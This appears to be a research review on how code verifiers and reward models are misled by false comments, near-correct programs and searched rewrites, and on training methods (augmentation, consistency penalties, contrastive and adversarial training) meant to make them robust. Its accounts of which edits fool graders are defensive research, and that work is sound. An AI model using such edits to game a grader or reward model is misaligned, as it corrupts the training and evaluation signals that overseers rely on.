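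The best verifier had much more trouble with nearly correct programs than with misleading comments. Its accuracy was 66.8% when the wrong programs passed 70–90% of their tests, even though nobody had altered them. `largest` would be one of these programs if two of its ten tests used only negative numbers. A verifier that traces it on a typical input will find nothing wrong.

Training probably contributed to this weakness. Every wrong program in the training set failed at least half of its tests, so the verifier could get its reward by detecting large faults. To reject a near-correct program, the verifier has to find the unusual input that makes the program fail. Prompted judges have similar trouble. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* reports that in 37% of false acceptances, the judge overlooked wrong behaviour, such as the lack of a null check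 that the task explicitly required.

Raising the reasoning limit from 4k to 8k improved accuracy on near-correct lists by 5 to 7 points for all three verifier sizes. Raising it again to 16k improved only the 14B verifier, from 61.7% to 66.8%. Nearly 10% of the 14B verifier's responses on these lists contained no readable answer. Excluding them would raise its accuracy to about 74%, still below the 90% it reached on ordinary lists.

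Near-correct programs are a particular problem when the verifier supplies rewards, because training uses the order of the whole list. The best verifier had a Kendall's tau of 0.60 on ordinary lists, 0.57 on altered lists and 0.31 on lists with near-correct programs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.31 means the verifier puts about 65% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

The study altered only ordinary lists, so it doesn't measure what happens when a near-correct program also has a misleading comment. I expect larger losses there, because a verifier that can't find the fault has little besides the comment to base its judgment on.

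### Other verifiers and other kinds of code

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), which shares two authors with the Aletheia study, tested existing reward models on pairs of programs with the same kinds of alteration. The 8B version of the reward model that Zhu and colleagues trained on test results scored 72–75%, depending on the programming language. Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model of the same size, scored 57–58%, where guessing would give 50%. On a separate benchmark of unaltered code, both scored about 87%. This suggests that training on test results helps with misleading comments.

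Such training isn't sufficient, though. AceCodeRM, another reward model trained on test results, scored only 62–65% at 32B. The researchers' own 32B reward model scored highest, at 81–83%. They trained it on a wide range of preferences about code, including security and readability as well as correctness. It outputs a score without written reasoning, so long reasoning may not be the only way to achieve robustness. The study doesn't give scores for the unaltered pairs, so it can't show how much accuracy each model lost.

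Almost all of this evidence comes from programming contests, where programs are short and tasks are fully specified. Verifiers for real repositories process much more text. *R2E-Gym* (2025) trained its verifier on 5,700 records of a coding agent's work, half of them successful. The verifier processes the whole record before judging the final patch. If the agent wrote along the way that its fix works, the verifier's input includes a claim much like the "correct" comments in the altered lists.

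*Dockerless* (2026) describes a verifier that explores the repository before giving its verdict. The researchers trained it on another model's investigations of patches, keeping only those whose verdicts matched the test results. Venkatkrishna and colleagues tried a similar method on contest programs, training only on a fixed set of correct responses. A 14B model trained this way scored 66.5% on ordinary lists and 59.0% on altered ones, far below the full method. The repository verifier can look up much more information, so it may do better, but because it was trained in a similar way, testing it with misleading comments would be especially worthwhile. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that graders that judge repository patches without running the code sometimes respond to style instead of function.

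## How is a grader trained to ignore rewrites?

Training a grader on test results teaches it which programs are correct, but doesn't directly teach it to give two versions of the same program the same verdict. To teach this, researchers can add rewritten programs to the training data, or penalise a model for scoring equivalent programs differently. Stronger methods change how the model represents programs internally, or train it on the most damaging rewrite a search can find. These methods have reduced the harm from rewrites in most experiments, but none has eliminated it. Most of the evidence comes from reward models for general text and from older models of code that weren't graders.

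### Reward models without special training

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, measured how rewrites affect reward models before trying to make the models more robust. They applied 28 transformations, including paraphrases, typos and edits to Python code, to RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They then checked how often ten leading reward models of late 2024 still preferred the better answer.

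Most of the transformations change both answers in the same way. Minifying a program may fairly lower its score, but minifying both programs in a pair shouldn't change which one wins. These are the results for the Python pairs, averaged over the ten reward models:

| Change to the two programs | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 70% | 99% |
| "# bad" after every line of both | 89% | 60% | 99% |
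| Both minified | 86% | 62% | 96% |
| Each followed by the other, as code that never runs | 43% | 13% | 81% |
| "# bad" on the better one, "# good" on the worse one | 32% | 10% | 63% |

When the comments favoured the worse program, eight of the ten reward models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Even adding "# bad" to both programs, which gives no clue about which is better, raised one model's accuracy from 70% to 91% and lowered another's from 80% to 60%.

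The appended code is a harder test than it looks because each text then contains both programs, and a reward model has to detect that only the first one runs. An unreachable assignment can occasionally break a Python function, as explained earlier, but this is unlikely to account for accuracies as low as 13%.

Rewriting ordinary text also lowered the reward models' accuracy. Paraphrasing lowered it by between 8 and 16 points for most of them. Replacing letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets cut one 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 92% to 59%. In RewardBench's maths problems, the right answers always put the result in a box and the wrong ones put it under a heading. Swapping these formats cut one model's accuracy from 95% to 73%, so it had probably been relying on the format.

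### Adding copies or penalising differences

The simplest remedy is data augmentation, which adds a rewritten copy of each training example with the same label. Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for answer y to task x, s the score that annotators gave it, and y′ the rewritten answer. The loss, which training tries to minimise, is

L = (r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, y′) − s)²

Wu and colleagues compared this with a penalty on the difference between the two scores:

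L = (r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the right score is 0.8, and the model gives 0.6 to the original and 0.2 to the rewrite. The augmentation loss is 0.40, and with α = 10 the penalty version is 1.64. If the model instead gave both answers 0.4, the augmentation loss would fall only to 0.32, but the penalty version would fall to 0.16. The penalty therefore favours consistent scores even when they are wrong. If α is too large, training may push the model towards giving every answer nearly the same score.

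The researchers trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a set of open-ended conversations with human scores, and had Llama-3-70B write the paraphrases. They set α to 10. Each cell shows accuracy before and after the benchmark's transformations:

| RewardBench subset | Standard training | Paraphrases added | Score penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
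| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Code and maths | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty gave the smallest drop in accuracy in every subset, but a smaller drop can also come from lower accuracy on the original answers. On hard chat questions, the penalty reduced the drop from 16.6 points to 8.7, and more than half of that reduction came from this lower starting accuracy. On safety questions, the model trained with the penalty was less accurate than the standard model both before and after the transformations.

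The code and maths result is more encouraging. Accuracy on transformed answers rose by 3.2 points, even though the training data contained no code or arithmetic. Accuracy on the originals fell by 1.7 points, and the transformations still lowered accuracy by almost 16 points.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the more consistent reward model chose better answers. They generated 64 answers to each prompt, took the one each reward model scored highest, and had Llama-3-70B compare the two. They also fine-tuned a model on each reward model's chosen answers and compared the resulting models in the same way. The reward model trained with the penalty did better throughout, winning up to 59% of the comparisons.

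To check for length bias, the researchers repeated the comparison on pairs that differed in length by at most three tokens. The penalty's win rates were 58% and 57% for Best-of-64 on two sets of prompts, and 52% after fine-tuning. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 pairs, so the 52% is consistent with no benefit. The same model wrote the paraphrases and judged the comparisons, so human judgments, or tests where the answers are programs, would be stronger evidence.

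### Bringing equivalent programs together

A model represents a program internally as a list of numbers, called a vector. Contrastive learning trains the model to give equivalent programs similar vectors and different programs dissimilar ones. A rewrite is then less likely to change anything computed from the vector, such as a score.

Researchers trained models of code to ignore rewrites well before language models became common graders. *Contrastive Code Representation Learning* (2020) introduced ContraCode, which used a compiler to produce variants of JavaScript programs. Corder, another early method, trained on rewritten programs to improve code search and summarisation. *ContraBERT* (2023) applied contrastive learning to pretrained models of code, but some of its edits, such as deleting random lines, can change what a program does.

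He, Xu and colleagues used the six rewriting rules described earlier in a method called invariant pretraining, or InvPT. They applied it to four encoders, which are small models that turn a program into a vector but don't write text. Each training batch contains original functions and a rewritten copy of each. For program i and its copy p, the ordinary contrastive loss is

L_i = −log [exp(s_ip) / Σ exp(s_ij)]

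Here s_ij is the similarity between the vectors of programs i and j, and the sum covers every program in the batch except i. The loss falls as the copy's term makes up a larger share of the sum.

A batch that contains the same function twice causes a problem. Suppose `largest` appears once with a renamed copy and again with a copy whose branches are reversed. For the first `largest`, the loss counts only the renamed copy as a match. Training therefore pushes the vectors of the other two versions away from its vector, even though one of them is the identical text.

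InvPT avoids this with a *multi-positive mask*, a table that marks every pair of programs derived from the same function. The researchers give each function an identifier computed from its original text, and all of its versions share that identifier. If P(i) is the set of other versions of program i in the batch, the loss becomes

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ over p in P(i) of log [exp(s_ip) / Σ exp(s_ij)]

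In the example, each of the four versions of `largest` now has three matches. This loss is smallest when those three contribute equally to the sum and unrelated programs contribute almost nothing. The ordinary loss is smallest when a single copy contributes the whole sum, which requires the other equivalent versions to move away.

The researchers added this loss to a standard training task in which the encoder predicts hidden words in both the original and the rewritten code. They also included easy examples, which were pairs of identical programs with different words hidden. They trained the encoders on Java and Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection. Training each encoder took about 20 hours on four H100 processors.

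### What InvPT recovered

He, Xu and colleagues tested the encoders on clone detection, which means finding other programs that solve the same problem, and on classification, which means identifying which of a fixed list of problems a program solves. Training had used one rewriting rule at a time, but the test applied every rule the language allowed, one after another.

One of the encoders, GraphCodeBERT, scored 82.2 on Java clone detection with the original programs and 53.5 with the rewritten ones. After InvPT, it scored 84.4 and 62.3 respectively. InvPT therefore recovered 8.8 points, about 31% of the drop caused by the rewrites.

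That was typical for clone detection, where InvPT recovered a median of 29.6% of the lost performance across four encoders and four datasets. For classification, the median was only 8.7%. InvPT improved the score on rewritten programs in all 32 comparisons and had little effect on scores for the originals, but most of the loss remained. The test programs were rewritten using the same six rules as the training data, which should have made the test easier.

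To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers retrained one encoder, CodeBERT, without some of them. These are its clone-detection scores on rewritten programs:

| Training | Java | Python | C++ | POJ104 (C and C++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No InvPT | 51.2 | 62.2 | 25.6 | 56.0 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 56.1 | 68.3 | 28.5 | 57.5 |
| Without identical pairs | 57.9 | 70.3 | 30.3 | 62.4 |
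| Full method | 59.3 | 70.6 | 31.4 | 62.0 |

Further training on original and rewritten code, without the contrastive loss, gave the encoder slightly more than half of its average gain on these rewritten programs. He, Xu and colleagues nonetheless call contrastive learning the main source of the improvement. The contrastive loss mattered most on POJ104, where training without it also made the encoder worse on the original programs.

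Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less, including most of the effect of the identical pairs, may be due to chance. The researchers also didn't compare the multi-positive mask with the ordinary contrastive loss, so the mask's practical benefit is unknown, although the argument for it is sound.

InvPT also helped with C++, although none of the rewritten training programs were in C or C++. On the main C++ dataset, it raised clone-detection scores by 3.4 to 5.8 points. He, Xu and colleagues suggest this is because loops, branches and variable names work similarly in all three languages, and the languages share many keywords and symbols. But InvPT recovered only about 12–19% of the loss in C++, compared with 28–34% in Java.

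These encoders are not graders. The correct answer in both tasks depends on which problem a program is meant to solve, and that is the same for the buggy `largest` and the repaired one. An encoder could do both tasks perfectly while giving the two functions identical vectors. A grader built this way would need a training signal that separates a program from its mutants, which InvPT lacks.

### Training on the worst rewrite

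A random rewrite may be one that the model already handles well. Adversarial training instead looks for a rewrite that the model gets wrong and trains on it. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, wrote the goal as

minimise over w: the average over (x, y) of [max over q in Q of L(w, q(x), y)]

For each program x with correct answer y, training finds the sequence of rewrites in the allowed set Q that gives the model the largest loss. It then adjusts the model's weights w to reduce that loss.

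Searching every sequence of rewrites is impractical because a single renaming can use any of thousands of names, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. So before training, the researchers prepared versions of each program that had a gap where a name or piece of text could go. During training, they filled the gap with a word likely to increase the loss, which they chose using the model's gradient, an estimate of how a small change in the input would affect the loss.

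They tested this on models that predict a function's name from its code. F1 measures how well the predicted words match the real name. These are the scores for Python functions from CodeSearchNet, with and without an attack that used one rewrite:

| Training | seq2seq, no attack | seq2seq, attacked | code2seq, no attack | code2seq, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 28.9 | 16.2 | 37.4 | 21.0 |
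| Rewritten copies added | 29.8 | 20.9 | 36.8 | 20.8 |
| Adversarial, random words | 36.6 | 29.8 | 37.6 | 22.5 |
| Adversarial, damaging words | 36.2 | 32.2 | 37.3 | 23.8 |

Adversarial training nearly doubled the score under attack for seq2seq, which processes code as a sequence of words. Filling the gaps with random words still gave most of that gain. The same training helped code2seq, which samples paths through the program's syntax tree, by less than 3 points. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that one rewrite changes many of these paths at once. The way a model represents code may therefore limit how much adversarial training can help.

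Training against one rewrite also helped against several. On a Java dataset, an attack with five rewrites cut the score of a normally trained seq2seq model from 32.3 to 9.8, but the adversarially trained version fell only from 37.8 to 29.7. This matters because training against every sequence of five would be far too slow. Around the same time, Bielik and Vechev combined adversarial training with two other defences. They let the model decline to answer, and they removed irrelevant parts of the program from its input.

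Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, adapted adversarial training to reward models for general text. If L_pref is the usual loss for ranking a better answer above a worse one, their penalty for an altered answer y′ has the form

L = L_pref + w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²

Here w is the strength of the penalty, not the model's weights. The penalty applies only when the alteration raises the score. That makes sense for the spelling changes and irrelevant sentences they studied, which shouldn't raise an answer's score but may justifiably lower it. A correctness grader also needs protection from rewrites that lower the score of correct code, so the two-sided penalty that Wu and colleagues used is a better fit.

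Tamber and colleagues got the strongest results by combining several kinds of adversarial training. They left out paraphrases because training on them had added little robustness. Wu and colleagues had found that training on paraphrases helped with many other transformations, but they tested on reWordBench, whose transformations are fixed in advance. Tamber and colleagues instead searched for harmful edits for up to 512 steps, guided by the model's own scores, and found that a shorter search could make a reward model look more robust than it was. Paraphrase training may therefore help with accidental variation but offer little protection against a deliberate search.

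An adversary can also write a new answer instead of altering an existing one. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored poorly. They added about 1,000 of these to the training data, each as the worse answer in a pair, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack stopped working.

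This method relies on disagreement between the reward models as a sign of low quality. In one experiment, disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with quality for adversarial answers, but only −0.05 for ordinary answers. For code, tests could often supply a more direct label, and a rewrite that preserves behaviour can keep the original program's label.

### Teaching invariance and sensitivity together

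Training, like testing, needs changes that *should* alter the score as well as rewrites that shouldn't. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combined the two in a method called Crome. It uses ordinary preference pairs, pairs in which a language model has improved or damaged one quality of an answer, such as its accuracy, and pairs that should tie. With Δ as the difference between the two scores in a pair, the loss is

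L = Σ over preference pairs of [−log σ(Δ)] + λ Σ over tied pairs of [−½ (log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ))]

In a preference pair, Δ is the better answer's score minus the worse one's, so the first part falls as Δ grows. The second part is smallest when Δ is zero. The researchers gave both parts equal weight by setting λ to 1.

Suppose a reward model gives the repaired version of `largest` a score of 2.0, the buggy version 1.0, and the repaired version with its variables renamed 0.5. A preference pair of the repaired and buggy versions has a fairly low loss of 0.31, because the model already ranks them correctly. But the renamed version is also correct, and it scores below the buggy one. A tie between the two correct versions has a loss of 0.95, compared with a minimum of 0.69. If training brings both correct versions to 2.0, the renamed one will score above the buggy one without a preference pair for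 those two. A second tie, between the buggy version and a renamed copy of it, would train the model not to give buggy code a higher score because its variables were renamed.

Crome makes its tied pairs by taking two answers to one question and presenting them as answers to an unrelated question. Neither answers the new question, so they should tie even if one is longer or better written. For code, the equivalent would be to present two sorting programs as solutions to a task about prime numbers.

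The researchers tested Crome on general text. With Gemma-2-9B as the starting model and training on pairs of answers, Crome averaged 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for standard training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other prompts. Crome was also the most accurate on 21 of 23 reWordBench transformations, which the researchers recreated because the original benchmark wasn't available.

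Crome's advantage over RRM is smaller in robustness than in accuracy. The transformations reduced Crome's accuracy by 19.8% in relative terms, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Crome does better on altered answers largely because it is more accurate overall.

Both kinds of pair helped, though. Training on the quality-changing pairs without ties gave worse results on both benchmarks than every version with ties. Pairs with an unrelated question worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style.

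Srivastava and colleagues warn that a paraphrase may accidentally change an answer's content, which would make the tie label wrong. Such mistakes are easier to catch in code.

In Best-of-N, GPT-4 compared the answers chosen by Crome and by the standard reward model. With 4 candidates, Crome won 28% of comparisons and lost 14%. With 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. In both cases, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties. Its margin was larger with 32 candidates because there were fewer ties.

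### How close are code graders to this?

Several code graders from 2026 are trained on mutations. *SemOPT* (2026) describes a reward model for programs that solve optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule. Its training adds small faults to correct programs and keeps the mutants that still run and return an answer. These look much like correct code, so the reward model can't succeed just by spotting crashes. As with mutations used for testing, someone still has to check that each fault changes the result.

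*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. The researchers made single changes to reference solutions for basic Python problems and kept an altered version only if it failed a test that the original passed, which gave them 7,358 buggy programs. They then trained a model to judge programs, with a reward of 0.3 for answering "correct" on any program and a separate reward, r, for giving an input that exposes a real bug. The model therefore expects more reward from claiming a bug only if its chance of finding such an input is greater than 0.3/r, and it can't earn r just by pointing to unfamiliar code.

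Half of the training prompts contained correct programs, and the researchers repeated each correct program to match its number of mutants. Replacing those repeats with rewritten versions would be a simple way to also teach the grader to ignore rewrites. Without rewritten versions, every correct program in the data has its original wording, so unusual wording is a sign of a bug.

Mutations can also improve a coding agent's tests. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) rewards an agent for writing tests that catch deliberately broken versions of a program. Removing this part of the training cut the precision of its verifier from 41.7% to 29.5%. That system runs the tests, though, so the result doesn't show that a grader that only reads text would improve as much.

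The reward models that Paul and colleagues trained show that tied pairs may not be essential. Their 32B model was the most robust to misleading comments in the comparison described earlier. Its training used more than 350,000 preference pairs about code, some with deliberately added bugs, but the researchers describe no ties between a program and its rewrite. If r_c and r_r are the scores of the better and worse programs, the loss has the form

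L = −log σ(r_c − r_r) − λ log P(better program | task) + μ(r_c + r_r)²

The second term keeps the model able to predict good code, and the third discourages extreme scores. Training the 8B model without these two terms lowered its average accuracy on ordinary code from 89.8% to 87.2%. Making the third term much stronger also lowered accuracy, because the scores became too close together to rank programs well. The researchers didn't report how either change affected robustness, so it's unclear whether the extra terms, the varied data or the model's size made it hard to mislead.

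Nobody seems to have published a code reward model trained on both test-confirmed mutants and tied rewrites. The materials for one already exist. A fair test would compare it with the same model trained on mutants alone.

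## Does learned invariance hold against rewrites it was not trained on?

Mostly not, on the evidence so far. Training on a rewrite usually protects a model against that rewrite, but much less of the protection carries over to other kinds of edit, and a deliberate search can still find versions that the model gets wrong. How robust a trained grader looks therefore depends on the test. Suppose its training data included programs with renamed variables and programs with added comments. It could face any of four tests, from easiest to hardest:

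| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| The same rewrites | New programs with renamed variables or an added comment |
| A new combination | Programs with both |
| A new family | Programs with converted loops |
| A search | For each program, whichever version the grader misjudges, if anyone can find one |

Nobody seems to have run all four on one code grader. The closest evidence comes from models that detect security flaws or identify who wrote a program. Detecting flaws is similar to grading because the model has to decide whether code contains a particular kind of fault.

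### The same rewrites, alone and combined

Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven models to tell which of 198 programmers had written a solution on LeetCode, a coding practice site. Two were versions of ContraBERT, whose contrastive pretraining had included renaming variables, renaming functions and reordering statements. Those three edits misled the ContraBERT models substantially less often than they misled CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, the models that ContraBERT builds on.

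ContraBERT's advantage was small over a wider range of edits. GPT-4 rewrote the programs according to 28 different instructions, producing 114,016 new versions. LeetCode accepted 42% of these as correct, and 35,498 remained after checks that GPT-4 had made the requested change and no others. These rewrites misled CodeBERT 17.8% of the time and its ContraBERT version 15.7%. The rates were 17.9% for GraphCodeBERT and 16.6% for its ContraBERT version. These averages include the kinds of edit used in pretraining, so the benefit on unfamiliar edits was probably smaller.

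Unlike in grading, names and layout are legitimate evidence of who wrote a program, so a model for identifying authors would do badly if it ignored them.

Combinations of edits can be harder than single edits because a model may handle each edit by relying on features that the edit leaves unchanged. Dipongkor and colleagues explain similarly why their smaller models were more robust. Those models used many features of the code, such as operators, comments and types, and most single edits left some of these unchanged. Several edits at once would leave fewer unchanged, but the study applied only one at a time.

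Other results on combinations are mixed. Encoders trained with InvPT on single rewrites typically recovered less than a third of the loss when He, Xu and colleagues applied all the rewrites together. One model that Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained against damaging single rewrites held up well against sequences of five. Asgari and colleagues say that compound rewrites, and how their parts interact, need more research.

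### What happens with a new family?

*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) directly tested whether training on one rewrite helps with another. Risse and Böhme used six detectors, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, most of which were near the top of a public leaderboard at the time. They wrote 11 rewrites, including renaming a function, reordering its parameters, adding unused code and inserting code from the training set as a comment.

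For each rewrite, they trained a detector on rewritten code, then tested it on code with the same rewrite and on code with each of the others. Let s(k, j) be the score after training with rewrite k and testing with rewrite j, where 0 means no rewrite. The two main results are averages of

same rewrite: s(k, k) − s(0, 0)

different rewrite: s(k, j) − s(0, 0), with j ≠ k

They ran this on two collections of C and C++ code, Devign and VulDeePecker. The score was accuracy for Devign and F1 for VulDeePecker. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the vulnerable functions and raises few false alarms. These are the average changes in points:

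| Rewrite used in training | Devign | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| The same as in the test | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| A different one | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training detectors on the same rewrite used to test them restored an average of 69.0% of the lost performance on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Training them on a different rewrite increased the loss by an average of 30.2% on Devign and 77.5% on VulDeePecker. The 77.5% figure overstates the harm because it averages each detector's percentage change, and one detector's loss more than tripled from only 0.6 points. Two of the six detectors lost slightly less on VulDeePecker with this training than without it.

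Risse and Böhme conclude that the detectors overfitted to the rewrites in their training data. But part of the extra loss may have occurred simply because the detectors weren't trained on the original code. Augmentation, as the researchers define it, replaces every function in the training set with a rewritten version instead of adding copies. Testing on a different rewrite therefore removed the edit present in training and also introduced a new one. Testing these detectors on unmodified code would have separated the two effects, but the procedure doesn't include that test.

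Mixing rewrites worked better. When each training function received a random rewrite other than the one used in the test, the detectors recovered part of their lost performance. However, several of the rewrites were similar, so the test rewrite did not always come from a new family. For example, a detector tested on one kind of added comment might have trained on another.

How robust UniXcoder appears depends heavily on which rewrites are used to test it. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that its performance stayed consistent under four rewrites of branches, loops and comparisons, while most other models got worse, and attributes this to UniXcoder's contrastive pretraining. But in Risse and Böhme's experiment on Devign, UniXcoder lost 4.3 points, more than any other detector, and adding a simple comment affected it far more than it affected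 the other detectors.

These detectors are small by current standards, and nobody seems to have repeated the cross-training experiment on newer models. In the nearest follow-up, *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They applied seven rewrites, such as renaming, extra spacing and unreachable code, only to the test programs. F1 fell by between 3.9 and 7.2 points when the models had been trained to give a verdict without an explanation. Larger models therefore still have the original weakness, but the study doesn't show whether training on some rewrites would help them with others.

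*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of text messages, suggests that whether learned invariance holds against a new edit depends on how the edit works. It describes a spam filter trained on two kinds of adversarial edit and tested on seven others. On unseen edits of the same class, the filter came within 2.3 points of one trained on the full set, but it was not robust enough against edits that changed how the characters were encoded.

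### Why doesn't covering more rewrites solve the problem?

Suppose a grader accepts the buggy `largest` function because of its false comment, so its developers add misleading comments to thousands of training programs. The grader could reduce its training loss by working out what each program returns or by ignoring everything after a `#`. If both methods give the right answers on the training data, they reduce the loss equally, but ignoring comments is much easier to learn.

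Someone could then put the same false claim in a docstring, which has no `#`, or rename the function `largest_of_any_list`. Adding docstrings to the training data would still leave function names uncovered. Even a single family of rewrites, such as renaming variables, is too large to cover completely. A program with ten variables and 1,000 possible names for each has about 10³⁰ renamed versions.

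Risse and Böhme also found evidence that their detectors weren't responding to the flaws themselves. They paired about 13,100 vulnerable functions from Devign with the developers' repaired versions. The detectors averaged 65.7% accuracy on ordinary test code but 43.4% on these pairs, where random guessing would score 50%. The detectors seem to have learned which kinds of function tend to contain flaws, and a repaired function still looks much like the vulnerable one.

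Training on the pairs themselves raised accuracy to only 59.8%. Wrong labels may explain some of the low score, since the researchers manually checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable and confirmed a vulnerability in 68. Even so, training a detector to ignore names and comments wouldn't teach it to recognise a repair.

### The worst rewrite

Worst-case accuracy measures how well a grader does when someone can choose among rewrites, which results for individual rewrites don't show. A program counts as a success only if the grader judges every version of it in the allowed set S correctly. If a grader is right about 19 of a program's 20 versions, its average accuracy on that program is 95%, but its worst-case accuracy is 0%.

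If S contains every behaviour-preserving rewrite, nobody can check them all. A search can show that a grader does badly in the worst case, but finding no failures doesn't show that it does well. Showing that would take a proof that covers every rewrite in S, and smoothing offers such guarantees only for limited kinds of edit.

Repeated attempts can quickly turn a small error rate into a large one. If each rewrite misleads a grader with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k rewrites succeeds is

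1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 6%, this is 27% for 5 rewrites, 71% for 20 and 99.8% for 100.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because a program that confuses a grader in one version is likely to confuse it in others. All of these cases have the same average error rate of 6%:

| How the mistakes are spread | Programs misjudged in at least one of 20 versions |
|---|---|
| Every program has a 6% chance each time | 71% |
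| Half have a 12% chance each time and half have none | 46% |
| One in ten has a 60% chance each time and the rest have none | 10% |
| The grader misjudges the same 6% every time | 6% |

The more the grader's mistakes fall on the same programs, the less it helps to try more rewrites. If the mistakes overlapped as little as possible, 20 rewrites could together mislead the grader on every program. A study therefore needs to report which versions of each program failed, not just the average error rate.

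A guided search can do better than random attempts because it uses the model's responses to decide what to try next. Dipongkor and colleagues tested both approaches on five models, including the two versions of ContraBERT. Variable names that GPT-4 chose without feedback misled the models 18–25% of the time, averaging 21%. A search tool called ALERT, which had access to the models' internal information, succeeded 67–80% of the time, averaging 72%. Even the models with contrastive training on renaming were therefore vulnerable to a search over names.

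The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from guidance and how much from extra attempts. Six independent attempts, each with a 21% success rate, would succeed at least once 76% of the time. A fairer comparison would give the unguided method as many attempts as the search.

### Training against a search

In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built STRIKE, a search tool that combines renaming with changes to a program's structure. They used it on three fairly small models, CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. Among programs that a model had first judged correctly, STRIKE found a version that misled the model for an average of 35.5% in clone detection and 98.5% in vulnerability detection.

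Changes in program behaviour explain little of the edits' success against vulnerability detectors. The researchers could run about 88% of the relevant programs before and after the edits, and at least 98% of those gave the same result, such as the same type of memory error. Among the programs with unchanged results, the edits still succeeded 96–98% of the time. But the detectors were weak targets, with only 64–65% accuracy on unmodified code.

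Duan and colleagues then tested whether training against one attack helps with others. They divided the test programs into two groups and ran each attack on the first group. They fine-tuned the models on the results and tested them on misleading versions that the attacks had found in the second group. Besides STRIKE, they used ALERT, which only renames, and CODA, which combines renaming with structural edits based on other programs. These are CodeT5's accuracies in vulnerability detection:

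| Attack used in training | STRIKE's versions | CODA's versions | ALERT's versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIKE | 68.8% | 60.7% | 65.7% |
| CODA | 45.8% | 53.3% | 48.1% |
| ALERT | 46.6% | 40.8% | 58.9% |

Training on CODA or ALERT helped most against the attack used in training. Training on STRIKE gave the best results against all three attacks, which supports the idea that training on a wider variety of edits generalises better. The exception was clone detection, where training on some of the other attacks protected better against their own edits than training on STRIKE did.

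All of these test sets were fixed. The researchers didn't run a new search against the fine-tuned models, and such a search could have found different weaknesses. The accuracies also aren't comparable with the 64% that CodeT5 scored on ordinary code, because the attacks started only from programs that a model had judged correctly.

### Could broader training or longer reasoning generalise?

The best evidence that training can help with unfamiliar edits comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase the same score. The average accuracy loss from transformations other than paraphrasing fell from 17.1 points to 8.9 on hard chat questions, and from 21.9 to 16.6 on code and maths. The loss from paraphrasing hardly changed on hard chat questions, and rose from 4.9 points to 5.5 on code and maths.

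This pattern would be surprising if the model had only learned to handle paraphrases. The penalty may instead have made it less sensitive to wording and format in general. The drops are also smaller partly because the model was less accurate on the original answers. Wu and colleagues expect that edits chosen to mislead a particular model would cause larger drops than their fixed set.

Teaching a model more about what code does may also make it more robust. Li and colleagues found that training their model to write equivalent programs made it less susceptible to rewrites in a code-editing test. In *ConceptCoder* (2026), training on concepts related to vulnerabilities made every model tested more robust to renaming and unused API calls. However, the rewrites in that study came from the NatGen tool, and Hort and colleagues had rejected every NatGen rewrite they examined because it changed the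 code's behaviour.

Longer reasoning has the strongest argument for it, because a grader that correctly traces what a program does will reach the same verdict after any rewrite, including one nobody anticipated. Venkatkrishna and colleagues' best verifier came fairly close to this when tested with misleading comments, which its training hadn't included, but their smaller verifiers did not.

Huang and colleagues also found a large benefit. When they trained their models to explain each verdict, the seven rewrites mostly reduced F1 by no more than 1.1 points. But the models became worse at finding vulnerabilities. They were only 52–54% accurate at telling vulnerable functions from repaired ones. About 56% of the functions in that dataset were vulnerable, so calling every function vulnerable would have scored higher. The rewrites therefore had little accuracy to reduce.

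The models did better when the safe functions were unrelated to the vulnerable ones, scoring 62–68%, so low accuracy probably doesn't explain all of their stability. Models trained without explanations scored higher on that task, at 75–82%. The explanations also contained mistakes about execution order and what library functions do. Reasoning protects a grader only if such details are correct, and a rewrite that makes the code harder to follow may cause more of these errors.

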